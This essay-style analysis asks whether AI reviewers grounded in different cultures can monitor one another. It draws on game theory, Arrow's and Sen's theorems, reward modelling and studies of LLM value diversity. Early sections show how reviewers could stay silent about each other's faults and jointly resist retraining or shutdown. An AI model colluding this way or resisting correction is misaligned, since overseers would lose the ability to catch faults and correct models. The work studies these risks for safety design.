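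The payoff table can show how much difference would be needed. Suppose each reviewer subtracts from its own score h times the other's score, so that h measures how much it minds the other doing well. When both stay silent, each gets 3 − 3h, and when both report, each gets 1 − h. Mutual silence is better for both whenever h is less than 1, although the thresholds rise as h increases.

| Hostility (h) | Chance of another review needed for silence to pay | Confidence needed that the other will choose alike |
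|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 87% | 93% |
| 1 | Silence never pays | Silence never pays |

Cultural difference would probably leave h near zero, because it doesn't by itself make reviewers hostile to one another. A reviewer that thinks a family should hear a diagnosis before the patient does has no reason to enjoy seeing another reviewer retrained. Its culture might still make a deal harder, either by making it harder to predict, which lowers r, or by making it care enough about honesty to report whatever the consequences. If designers deliberately raised h, reviewers would benefit from one another's disgrace and so have a reason to make false accusations.

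How faithfully each AI holds its culture's values matters more. A reader of *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* objected that AIs partly aligned with humanity would have the most in common and would form a coalition, as the Allies did against the Axis in the Second World War. Five AIs that each cared about the people of a different country might bargain with one another and still leave all those people well off. It would be more worrying if the AIs repeated their cultures' opinions in conversation but acted on aims that came from elsewhere, such as training methods common to all of them.

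### Silence without a deal

Some of those aims might be the same however different the AIs' values were. An AI whose goal is to protect patients' privacy and one whose goal is to keep families involved will both fail if someone switches them off. Each also has a reason to avoid retraining that would change its goal and to gain resources that would help it succeed. This tendency of many different final goals to lead to the same intermediate ones is called instrumental convergence.

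With a small change to the payoffs, AIs in this position don't need a deal to stay silent about each other's faults. Suppose any report of a fault leads the overseers to investigate and retrain every reviewer, including the one that reported it. Reporting is then worth 1 whatever the other AI does. Silence is worth 3 if the other is also silent and 1 if it isn't, so silence is never worse and is sometimes better. The reviewers don't have to communicate, trust one another or expect to meet again. Most of Drexler's conditions, such as narrow communication and single decisions, therefore do little to prevent this silence.

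Designers could remove this incentive by guaranteeing that an honest report never harms the AI that makes it, but they could not sensibly promise never to correct that AI for its own faults. Yudkowsky thinks training will not reliably make AIs accept correction, because accepting it conflicts with almost any goal. In MIRI's list he compares this to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 for 222 + 222. The system might learn to give that answer in training and go back to 444 when the problems changed.

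The comparison assumes that capable AIs will have lasting goals that shutdown would frustrate. Drexler disputes this. He regards intelligence as an ability to perform tasks, which doesn't require a mind with its own plans, and he pointed out in 2022 that developers trained language models mainly to predict text. An AI that answers one question and then stops has little reason to avoid shutdown. His objection is weaker for today's agents, which work on long tasks and are trained with rewards for success. The argument that AIs would side with one another is only about incentives, but experimenters have begun to test whether models protect one another from shutdown.

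Cultural grounding doesn't remove this shared interest and could strengthen it. Suppose the overseers plan to retrain all five reviewers to apply a single international standard on what to tell patients. The more each reviewer cares about its own culture's view, the more reason it has to resist. All five could resist the retraining even if they had disagreed about every case they had reviewed.

### When there is nothing to report

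*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI colluding or even seeking power. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people's influence as customers and taxpayers would shrink with them. Governments could come to resemble those of oil states, which can ignore their citizens because their revenue comes from elsewhere.

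Competition would drive each step. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. Students would stop training for work they expected AI to take over, which would make it more necessary to give that work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this could happen even if every AI did what its users asked.

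In the clinics, the medical AI might begin by drafting letters. A year later it might be ranking patients by urgency, because it does this better than the nurses. The clinics might then stop training nurses to do it, and after ten years nobody on the staff could do the work themselves. All five reviewers would have approved every action, and correctly, because each one matched the logs, helped patients and broke no culture's rules, so a monitor that looks for faults in individual actions would find nothing to flag.

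Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let institutions correct one another can also carry harm. A state can regulate a market, but a tobacco company can use its profits to influence governments and public opinion. A remedy in one place can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who lose their jobs to AI, they depend more on the state and it depends less on them. Mutual monitoring among AIs could have a similar effect. Having five more AIs inspect each AI might catch more faults, but it would take that work away from people, who would gradually forget how to do it.

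Drift is especially hard for monitors that judge by culture to handle, because AI may change the culture. Kulveit and colleagues point out that stories, advice and arguments written by AI feed back into the training of later AIs, and that culture shapes what people want as well as expressing it. Suppose that after twenty years of AI advice most Nigerians are content to let an AI decide what their parents' doctors tell them. A Nigerian reviewer trained on opinion at that time would approve, while one trained on the opinions of 2026 would object on the basis of views that people no longer held. Neither could tell whether Nigerians had changed their minds freely.

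The argument is a forecast, and much of it depends on AI replacing people in nearly all mental work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to find others. Even if AI left people little other work, voters could use laws and taxes to keep some of their influence. Monitors could also watch for drift directly if someone assigned them to. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, of major company decisions and of popular culture. A reviewer that measured how many decisions each clinic's staff could still make unaided would be able to report the drift.

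Someone would then have to act on the report and give something up to do so. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considers futures in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks happened with the rise of agriculture. He names three things that could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among countries, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. Five AIs that could only raise alarms would provide none of these, though their measurements might help countries check whether others were keeping an agreement.

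## The case that no rule can turn many cultures' verdicts into humanity's

Suppose the five reviewers are honest, report every fault they find and never collude. Some critics argue that the proposal would still fail on contested cases, because the panel would have to turn conflicting verdicts into one. Economists and philosophers call a procedure for doing this a social choice rule, and over the past 75 years they have proved several theorems about what no such rule can do.

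### What a vote could be right about

Condorcet's jury theorem works only where one option is objectively correct. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind all jury theorems. Some critics object that political choices are about values, so voters often have no truth to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this depends partly on the question. Asking British voters whether they prefer to stay in the European Union collects preferences, while asking whether membership is better for the country seems to call for a judgment that could be true or false. The 2016 referendum asked what the country "should" do, which voters could read as either question.

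A designer could make the jury theorem apply again by asking each reviewer whether most people in the five countries would accept telling a patient's family first, instead of whether it is right. The new question has a correct answer. But the panel would then be estimating majority opinion, which a survey could do better, and a minority that rejected the practice would have no new reason to accept it.

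Some philosophers believe that moral questions have correct answers. If so, the theorem could apply to the patient's family, provided each reviewer was more likely to be right than wrong. But designers couldn't check that condition, because they have no record of moral truth comparable to the log they use to measure how often a reviewer notices a false prescription report.

### A majority that goes round in circles

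Three blocs of cultures might have to choose one policy for how clinics disclose a grave diagnosis. Clinics could tell the patient first, tell the family first, or ask every patient in advance what they would want.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Tell the patient | Ask in advance | Tell the family |
| Bloc 2 | Ask in advance | Tell the family | Tell the patient |
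| Bloc 3 | Tell the family | Tell the patient | Ask in advance |

Each ranking makes sense. Bloc 1 cares most about the patient's right to know. Bloc 2 wants patients to choose, but if they can't, it would rather rely on the family than risk shocking the patient. Bloc 3 trusts families. It thinks it is crueller to ask healthy people how they would like to hear that they are dying than to give sick people the news.

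Two of the three blocs prefer telling the patient over asking in advance, two prefer asking in advance over telling the family, and two prefer telling the family over telling the patient. So whichever policy the clinics adopt, a majority would prefer one of the others. The five reviewers could reach the same deadlock if they split two, two and one, because any two blocs would hold at least three votes.

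Condorcet discovered this paradox too. It gives whoever sets the order of the votes power over the result. An organiser who wanted the family told first would start with a vote between telling the patient and asking in advance. Telling the patient would win, then lose to telling the family. Each of the other two options would win under a different order.

Such cycles may be uncommon. If five reviewers each ranked three policies at random, a cycle would appear about 7% of the time. Real cultures don't rank policies at random, so the actual rate could be higher or lower. If cycles were the only problem, a designer might accept an occasional deadlock or look for a better way to count votes.

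### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, showed in 1951 that every other way of combining rankings has a defect too. Earlier writers had examined voting methods one at a time, but Arrow listed properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions. Each rule in the table's last column breaks one condition and meets the other four.

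| Condition | What it requires of the panel | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings the reviewers submit | Majority votes on each pair, used only where the rankings cannot produce a cycle |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority votes on each pair, used everywhere |
| Weak Pareto | If every reviewer prefers one policy to another, so does the panel | A fixed ranking written into a treaty |
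| Non-dictatorship | No reviewer's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want | Always following the Brazilian reviewer |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The panel's ranking of two policies depends only on how the reviewers rank those two | The Borda count |

Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The last condition is the least obvious. In a Borda count over three policies, each reviewer gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. Suppose three of five reviewers rank telling the patient first, telling the family second and asking in advance third. The other two rank telling the family first, telling the patient second and asking in advance third. Telling the patient wins by 8 points to 7. Now suppose those two reviewers move asking in advance up to second place, above telling the patient.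 Telling the patient drops to 6 points, and telling the family wins with 7. The panel has reversed its ranking of the two leading policies, although no reviewer has changed its own ranking of those two.

Arrow's theorem proves less than the political scientist William Riker thought when he took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. With only two options, such as allowing or blocking a single action, majority voting meets all five conditions. A rule can also easily respect a unanimous verdict, so the theorem is no obstacle when everyone agrees that something is a fault. And the theorem covers only rules that use rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone feels. Rules that compare the strength of different people's preferences can escape it, though Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense.

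A seemingly small change to Arrow's conditions leads back to the veto. A designer might let the panel's ties be inconsistent, so that it could treat A as tied with B, and B as tied with C, while still preferring A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, the only rules this allows are oligarchies, in which the members of some group get their way whenever they all agree, and each member can stop the panel from ranking an option above one that member prefers. If all five reviewers belong to the group, each has a veto. The panel would still condemn the false prescription report, but it would declare the three policies on grave diagnoses tied, and the clinics would probably continue their current practices.

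### Reviewers that vote strategically

The two reviewers that moved asking in advance up to second place might have kept their original views and misreported their ranking to get the policy they really wanted. In the 1970s, Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner from rankings, any of three or more options can win, and no voter is a dictator, then a voter can sometimes get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking. Lying won't help in every vote, and it requires a good guess about how the others will vote. But AIs might make such guesses well, especially about other AIs that share their backbone model. An overseer who saw the ballots could not tell a tactical ranking from one that sincerely reflected a culture's values. A reviewer that cared deeply about its culture's values would also have a reason to lie to advance them,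 so grounding it more firmly in those values could make its votes less honest.

Voters may have a reason to misreport even when they all want the correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a juror, one of eleven, whose evidence points to guilt. Her vote matters only if the other ten split five to five. In that case the evidence would stand at six to five, which may be too weak to convict on, so she votes to acquit. If all eleven have evidence of guilt and reason this way, they acquit the defendant. Dietrich and Spiekermann think that a voter who cares even a little about voting truthfully will rarely misreport, because one vote seldom decides the outcome. But one vote decides the outcome much more often on a panel of five than in a national election.

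### Two cultures, each sovereign at home

Even letting each culture decide its own affairs can conflict with what everyone wants, as the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen showed in 1970.

Suppose doctors in one country tell the family first, while doctors in another tell the patient. Each country prefers its own practice at home but cares more about changing the other's. The first thinks blunt news does the most harm in the second, where many patients live far from their relatives. The second thinks silence does the most harm in the first, where patients have few other ways to learn the truth. Each country ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

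| Whom doctors tell in the first country | Whom doctors tell in the second country | First country's rank | Second country's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Family | 1 | 4 |
| Patient | Family | 2 | 2 |
| Family | Patient | 3 | 3 |
| Patient | Patient | 4 | 1 |

If each country controls its own clinics, both keep their present practices, an outcome each ranks third. But both would rather swap practices, which each ranks second. So no rule can give them the swap they both prefer and also leave each country in control of its own clinics. Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two parties the final say over some matter of their own.

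The conflict arises only because each country cares what the other does. Mutual monitoring makes such conflict more likely, because each AI's task is to judge the others' conduct. The designers could tell each AI to ignore foreign practices that the cultures disagree about, but the AIs would then check one another only for faults that all the cultures recognize.

Many people would think the swap absurd and would let each country keep its own practice. If they are right, an outcome can be unacceptable even when every culture agrees on it, so aggregate alignment involves more than finding what every culture prefers.

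Sovereignty also makes sense only for matters that are one party's own. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) uses the colour of a person's wallpaper as a case where Sen's idea of liberty is sensible, and contrasts it with state surveillance, where the same idea would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over parts of a policy that affects everyone. A bedside conversation is fairly close to the wallpaper case, but the decision to release an AI system that people in every country will use is closer to the surveillance case.

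### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

A panel that has to explain its decisions can also contradict itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose all five reviewers accept that the medical AI must not stay silent at the bedside if silence would deceive the patient and nothing about the case would justify deception. If either condition is false, the AI may stay silent. The reviewers then judge a particular case.

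| | Would silence deceive the patient? | Is deception unjustified here? | Block the silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewers 2 and 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewers 4 and 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | No, 4 to 1 |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the panel's majority views conflict. Each of the two reasons for blocking the silence has majority support, yet four of the five reviewers would allow it. The panel must block it if it votes on the reasons and follows the result, but must allow it if it votes only on the verdict. The designer has to choose between these procedures, and in this case that choice affects the outcome more than any reviewer's opinion does.

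Voting on the verdict gives four reviewers what they want, which makes it look more democratic. But clinics need reasons they can apply to the next patient, and the majority's reasons here support the opposite decision. In 2002, List and Pettit proved a theorem about rules that accept any consistent set of judgments and treat all voters alike and all propositions alike. When the propositions are logically connected in this way, no such rule always produces a complete and consistent set of collective judgments.

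*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) analyses a similar failure in elections. Thirteen voters elect a member of the House of Representatives, a senator and a governor. The paper assumes the voters agree that if a Republican wins the House seat, a Republican should win at least one of the other two offices. Separate majority votes for each office can still give the Republicans only the House seat.

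### How the weights decide the result

Before a panel can vote, somebody has to decide how much each vote counts. Xu and colleagues gave each of the five countries one agent, a natural choice for an experiment. A panel meant to represent people equally would weight each reviewer by its country's population. A common compromise is to weight by the square root of population, which gives larger countries more votes in total but fewer per person. The table uses rounded populations.

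| Country | Population | Equal votes | Weighted by population | Weighted by square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.4 billion | 20% | 71% | 46% |
| Nigeria | 235 million | 20% | 12% | 19% |
| Brazil | 213 million | 20% | 11% | 18% |
| Mexico | 130 million | 20% | 7% | 14% |
| New Zealand | 5 million | 20% | 0.3% | 3% |

With equal votes, each New Zealander counts for as much as 280 Chinese people. With population weights, the Chinese reviewer wins every vote, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense. With square-root weights, the Chinese reviewer needs the support of the Nigerian, Brazilian or Mexican reviewer, and those three together can outvote it, so New Zealand's 3% of the total weight never changes a result.

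Suppose the Chinese and Mexican reviewers condemn an action and the other three accept it (another invented split). Given these same judgments, the panel allows the action with equal votes and blocks it with either of the other weightings.

Population weights don't guarantee that the majority's view prevails, either. If 51% of Chinese people held a view and the Chinese reviewer cast all of its 71% of the vote for it, 36% of the people in the five countries would have decided for everyone. The reviewer could divide its vote in proportion to opinion, but then it would be reporting a survey instead of making a judgment.

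Someone also has to decide what counts as one culture. If Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba reviewers replaced the Nigerian one, and each reviewer had one vote, Nigeria's share would rise from one vote in five to three in seven. The reviewers can't settle such questions by voting, because the designers would have to choose each vote's weight before counting the votes.

### Values without a common scale

Arrow's theorem assumes that each voter can rank all the options. Even a single culture may be unable to do this if the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that values such as liberty, equality, justice, mercy and honesty often have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes that, if he was right, no consistent utility function (a formula that scores every outcome) can fully represent human values.

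Two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose a daughter can't choose between telling her sick father the truth and sparing him. If the options were equal, a small improvement to one, such as a gentler doctor, would settle the matter. If she still can't choose after that improvement, the options probably weren't equal. An AI that scored them 71 and 70 would be more precise than her values are.

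The medical AI still has to choose whom to speak to first. *The Specification Trap* argues that a system in this position can weigh the values anyway, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Weighing them assumes the common scale that Berlin denied, and an arbitrary choice doesn't follow from anyone's values. Asking a person every time would be too slow for a system that makes many decisions. But a panel might need to ask only about the contested cases, so the delay would depend on how common those cases are.

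More information might not help. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that some disagreements about values are partly about which facts matter, so an appeal to facts can't resolve them. It draws on Berlin, Bernard Williams and Rawls to argue that people should be able to see such conflicts when they deliberate. On that view, a panel that divided three to two should publish the split and each side's reasons. This would be more honest than publishing only the verdict, but the clinics would still have to follow one side.

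Berlin's claim is controversial, and it doesn't rule out every comparison. No one needs a common scale to see that a doctor who hides a diagnosis to conceal his own mistake behaves worse than one who hides it out of mercy.

### The same problem inside AI training

Developers combine conflicting judgments long before any panel meets, whenever they train a model on people's preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on what this training does when people disagree. In the usual method, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y), so that the scores predict people's choices:

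P(y is preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

This method treats disagreement as random error around a single correct ranking. When people really disagree, it works as a voting rule. If developers had unlimited comparisons and could score every response separately, the reward model would rank responses exactly as a Borda count does, by the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers each one to a randomly chosen rival. This favours responses that most people find tolerable over ones that some love and others hate. That makes it attractive for finding compromises, but critics complain that it rewards blandness. A Nigerian reviewer trained this way might avoid the views on which Nigerians are most divided.

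The training also inherits the Borda count's sensitivity to which options are listed. Halpern and colleagues pay particular attention to near-duplicates, because language models produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the earlier Borda example drops the option of asking in advance. Three reviewers prefer telling the patient and two prefer telling the family first, so telling the patient wins by 3 points to 2. If telling the family first by telephone is then added, and every reviewer ranks it just below the original version, telling the family first wins by 7 points to 6. The number of paraphrases in the training data can have a similar effect, even though it reflects nobody's values.

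Training can then turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, and the untrained model gives each equally often. The reward model will score the first higher by about 0.41. By the standard formula for the best-trained model, the model will then give the first response 1.5^β times as often as the second, where β measures how hard the developer optimises for reward. With β at 1, the model gives the majority's response 60% of the time. With β at 5, it does so 88% of the time, and with β at 10, 98%.

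A reward model can rank responses wrongly even when everyone agrees which is better. Real reward models can't score each response separately, because they have to generalise to responses nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second. The proof doesn't show that this is common, but it means that training could in principle make a reviewer worse at recognising faults that everyone in its culture agrees on.

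Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If half a population prefers one response and half prefers the other, everyone might be almost indifferent, or the two halves might be bitterly opposed. Developers can't tell which from one comparison per person. Near-indifference hardly matters, but bitter opposition is the kind of case that reviewers from different cultures are supposed to detect.

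*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to this kind of training. It infers from Arrow's that no unique voting rule would let developers give equal treatment to everyone who rates responses, and from Sen's that a democratic method can't let more than one rater build in private ethical preferences regardless of what the others want. The first inference needs care because developers can count all raters equally, for example by using the Borda count. However, Arrow's theorem does mean that any rule they choose will break at least one of his conditions.

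### Does the impossibility extend to many systems?

Several researchers argue that no single AI system can be fairly aligned with everyone. In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define universal moral alignment as a policy under which an AI takes only actions that every cultural group finds acceptable. They argue that when groups disagree, no single policy can achieve this without becoming empty, for instance by always refusing to act. Their conclusion follows if the groups have no acceptable action in common, but not merely because they disagree about one action. For example, two cultures may disagree about telling the family first but both accept asking in advance.

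Habib and colleagues also argue that averaging fairly across groups can leave every group dissatisfied. Suppose each group gives full approval, 1, to its own preferred action and 0.2 to every other, and requires an average of at least 0.5. An AI that takes each group's preferred action equally often scores 0.6 with two groups, 0.47 with three and 0.36 with five, so it satisfies no group once there are three or more. They attribute part of this argument to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about voters misreporting their rankings and doesn't imply it. The arithmetic holds without the theorem, but the example assumes that no compromise action would get, say, 0.6 from every group.

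Henselmans and three co-authors go further in a 2026 manuscript, *Unified AI alignment is impossible*, arguing that a single system can't be fairly aligned with multiple stakeholders at all. Their organisation, the Aithos Foundation, calls the search for one universal value system "both impossible and undesirable". In a later paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) hold that an AI can still be expected to choose an option that every stakeholder prefers and every relevant authority permits. Sen's paradox can't arise in that case, because nobody's authority conflicts with what everyone wants.

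Libert and colleagues tested nine models on this minimum, using three simulated workplace dilemmas. In one, a customer of a financial service asked about its data policy. Some versions removed the dilemma by making everyone agree. For example, the company's legal team warned that its internal documents contained errors, and the customer was happy to read the policy online. Across these versions, GPT-5.4 always chose the agreed answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only about 72% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In the real dilemmas, rewording the same facts moved one model's rate of choosing an action by as much as 99 percentage points. None of these AIs had a cultural identity or sat on a panel. But Arrow's theorem assumes that voters have definite rankings, and a reviewer has no definite ranking if its verdict depends on how a report is worded.

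Habib and colleagues suggest giving each group its own expert model and adding an adjudicator to handle conflicts, which is close to the proposal for culture-grounded AIs. But the adjudicator needs a rule for turning the groups' rankings into a decision. Arrow's theorem is about the relation between those rankings and the decision, so it applies equally to one system that must satisfy five cultures and to five reviewers that must reach a single verdict.

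*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) disagrees, arguing that AI agents can sidestep the theorem by negotiating compromises that leave some better off and nobody worse off. Its evidence is 600 debates in which two agents with different ethical commitments divided scarce resources among eight patients. In several cases neither agent's first proposal was ethically adequate, but their final agreement met fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. When the aligned agent followed prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worst off matter most, however, the agents' allocations did not fit it.

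Negotiation can find good options that the agents had overlooked, but it doesn't refute Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. In the cycle over grave diagnoses, every change of policy makes at least one bloc worse off, so negotiators who looked only for changes that harmed nobody would keep whatever policy they started with. They might escape by inventing a fourth policy or by trading concessions on other issues. Otherwise they would need a rule for ending the negotiation, and that rule would face the same objections as before. They might also appear to agree only because some agents had given in to the majority.

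Having many systems helps most when they don't need to reach one decision. The Nigerian reviewer could govern bedside conversations in Lagos and the New Zealand reviewer those in Auckland, with neither able to overrule the other. Arrow's theorem wouldn't apply, because nobody would be combining their rankings. This division wouldn't work for the medical AI itself if all five countries used the same model. Retraining it to be more candid with patients in Auckland could also change what it told families in Lagos, so the five countries would have to decide together whether to retrain it.

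## Do AIs assigned to different cultures really hold different values?

The voting paradoxes arise only if the reviewers disagree. Five culture-grounded AIs that gave nearly the same answers would seldom deadlock, but their agreement would come from similarities in their training and would not show what the five cultures accept. The proposal therefore needs AIs whose answers to questions about values differ, a property called value diversity, and they need to differ in the ways that people in their cultures do. Xu and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure both.

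### How to score a group of AIs

Their measure uses the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has run in seven waves. The latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). In one set of questions, people rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable they find actions such as divorce and euthanasia. Xu and colleagues used answers that people in 57 countries gave between 2017 and 2020. Of the 260 questions, they kept the 223 about values and dropped the 37 about the details of daily life.

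Each AI received a two-sentence instruction, which said that it was a respondent from Brazil, for example, and should answer from typical Brazilian values. It answered every question with a number. Let xₖ be its answer to question k, let μₖ be the most common answer among people in its country, and let Δₖ be the largest possible difference on that question, which is 3 if there are four options. The AI's alignment with its country is

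Align(x, μ) = 1 − √(Σ(xₖ − μₖ)²) / √(ΣΔₖ²),

where the sums run over all the questions. Diversity compares the AIs with one another instead. For two AIs with answers x and y, it is

Div(x, y) = √(Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²) / √(ΣΔₖ²).

A group's alignment is the average over its members, and its diversity is the average over all pairs of members. The results below show both multiplied by 100. The human benchmark for diversity uses the same pairwise average, applied to the most common answers in each country.

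Suppose a survey has only two questions, one with four options and one with five. The largest possible distance is then √(3² + 4²), or 5. The table compares invented human answers with those of two pairs of AIs.

| | First question | Second question | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Brazil 1, Nigeria 4 | Brazil 2, Nigeria 4 | – | 72 |
| First pair of AIs | Brazil 2, Nigeria 3 | Brazil 2, Nigeria 4 | 80 | 45 |
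| Second pair of AIs | Brazil 1, Nigeria 4 | Brazil 1, Nigeria 5 | 80 | 100 |

Every AI here is one step away from its country's answers, so each has an alignment of 1 − 1/5, or 80. But the first pair's errors bring its two AIs closer together, making them less diverse than the people they represent. The second pair's errors push its AIs further apart, making them more diverse than the people they represent. The alignment scores don't show this difference.

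High diversity isn't good in itself, because two AIs that picked answers at random from four options would score about 53, more than the real human figure.

### Five countries on one model

In the main test, five AIs with the identities of Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand all ran on the same backbone model. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with 18 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Llama families. People in the five countries scored 44.07 for diversity. The most diverse group of AIs, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.12, and the least diverse, on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 20.44. The AI groups were therefore 46% to 82% as diverse as the people. Newer models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, while the older and smaller GPT-5 mini scored 31.43.

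Some of this diversity is due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. When Xu and colleagues gave all five AIs the Chinese identity, the groups still scored between about 5 and 15, depending on the model. If this randomness is unrelated to the assigned culture, it adds to the squared distances, so noise of 15 would raise a true score of 26 to about 30, an increase of about 4 rather than 15.

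Diversity and alignment were almost uncorrelated across the 18 groups (r = −0.12, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none). The estimate is imprecise because there were so few models (95% confidence interval −0.56 to 0.37). For example, the AIs on Grok 3 stayed close to their countries' answers but also close to one another, while those on Gemini 2.5 Pro differed more from one another and matched their countries less well. A hospital board that checked each reviewer against its own country could therefore still end up with a panel whose members give nearly the same answers.

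Using several backbone models increased diversity a little. Xu and colleagues calculated the scores for all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five identities. The best mixture scored 1.65 points higher on diversity than the best single-model group, which closes about a fifth of the gap with people. Some of that gain may be luck, since the best mixture's score is the highest of 1.89 million calculated from the same pool of answers.

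Choosing different countries didn't close the gap either. Adding 14 countries, including Ethiopia, Germany, India, Russia and Thailand, made 19 cultures and 11,628 possible groups of five. On three recent models, the most diverse of these groups scored between 29.2 and 35.5. As the groups grew from two AIs to nineteen, the gap between them and groups of the same number of human populations widened.

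The human benchmark has its own weakness, because it reduces each country to its most common answers. If 51% of one population agree with a statement and 49% of another do, they are almost identical, but the benchmark counts them as opposites. An AI that gave a middling answer for both countries would look too uniform even though it described the people fairly well. The true gap may therefore be smaller than eight points. An assigned identity is also the shallowest kind of cultural grounding, and AIs trained further on a culture's texts might give different results.

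### When the AIs see one another's answers

Social psychologists have suggested that people who meet outsiders may hold more firmly to their own group's views. To test whether AIs do the same, Xu and colleagues had each AI answer a question again after seeing the previous answers of the other four in its group. The groups' diversity fell on all six models tested, by an average of 1.27 points, while alignment usually rose slightly. After five rounds, no group had returned to its original diversity.

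This is a small loss, about 4% of a score of 30. But the AIs saw only one another's numbers. Nobody gave them reasons to change their minds or asked them to reach a joint decision, as a panel of reviewers would have to.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether diversity affects a practical choice. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money. The researchers described 13 projects, including a religious heritage festival, a network of safety cameras, a green energy programme and support centres for immigrants. Each AI chose four projects and repeated the exercise 20 times, so a group of five cast 400 votes. The researchers compared the most and least diverse groups of countries from their earlier analysis. The less diverse group gave most of its votes to a few projects, while the more diverse group spread its votes more widely. The pattern was the same on three backbone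 models.

As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show that diversity caused the wider spread, because the two groups contained different countries. People in the second set of countries might want different things from public spending. A better test would keep the same five countries and vary only how far apart the AIs' answers were. Spreading votes widely is also not always an improvement, since residents who badly needed two projects might prefer to fund those two properly.

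### Values without countries

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, gave agents personal values instead of nationalities. They took the values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes power, security, tradition and benevolence. To give an agent its values, they had Llama 3.1 70B, the model behind every agent, write a story about resolving an ethical dilemma and then reflect on the values it showed. The agents talked freely in communities of 4, 10 and 30 for 25 rounds, and then each proposed two rules for its community.

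Huang and colleagues sorted the proposed rules by the political philosopher they most resembled. Among agents with no assigned values, nearly 90% of the rules were "Rousseauian", stressing consensus and the common good. Among agents with assigned values, 80.3% were Rousseauian and 15.7% were "Lockean", stressing individual rights and fair procedure. Agents that valued power or security were more likely to propose rules about hierarchy and order. The assigned values did affect what the agents proposed, but most of the rules were still Rousseauian.

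Larger and more varied communities also scored higher on the researchers' own measure of collective behaviour, which combined factors such as the depth of conversation and the quality of the rules. Growing from 4 to 10 agents raised scores more than growing from 10 to 30. Huang and colleagues warn in their abstract that extreme differences cause instability, but the scores they report rise steadily with diversity. They call the work exploratory and had no human communities for comparison.

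Some values may make a group of AIs work less well. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a later study of simulated communities, found that strengthening benevolence in every agent made the community more stable, while strengthening tradition made it less stable. A designer who wanted a panel to run smoothly would therefore have a reason to weaken tradition, and the panel would then represent the many cultures that centre on tradition less faithfully.

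### How alike different models' answers are

Mixing models may add so little diversity because different models tend to produce similar text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 leading models 100 requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They used software to represent each response's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the responses were. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and the American model GPT-4o, it was 81%. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not be truly diverse if its members were trained in similar ways.

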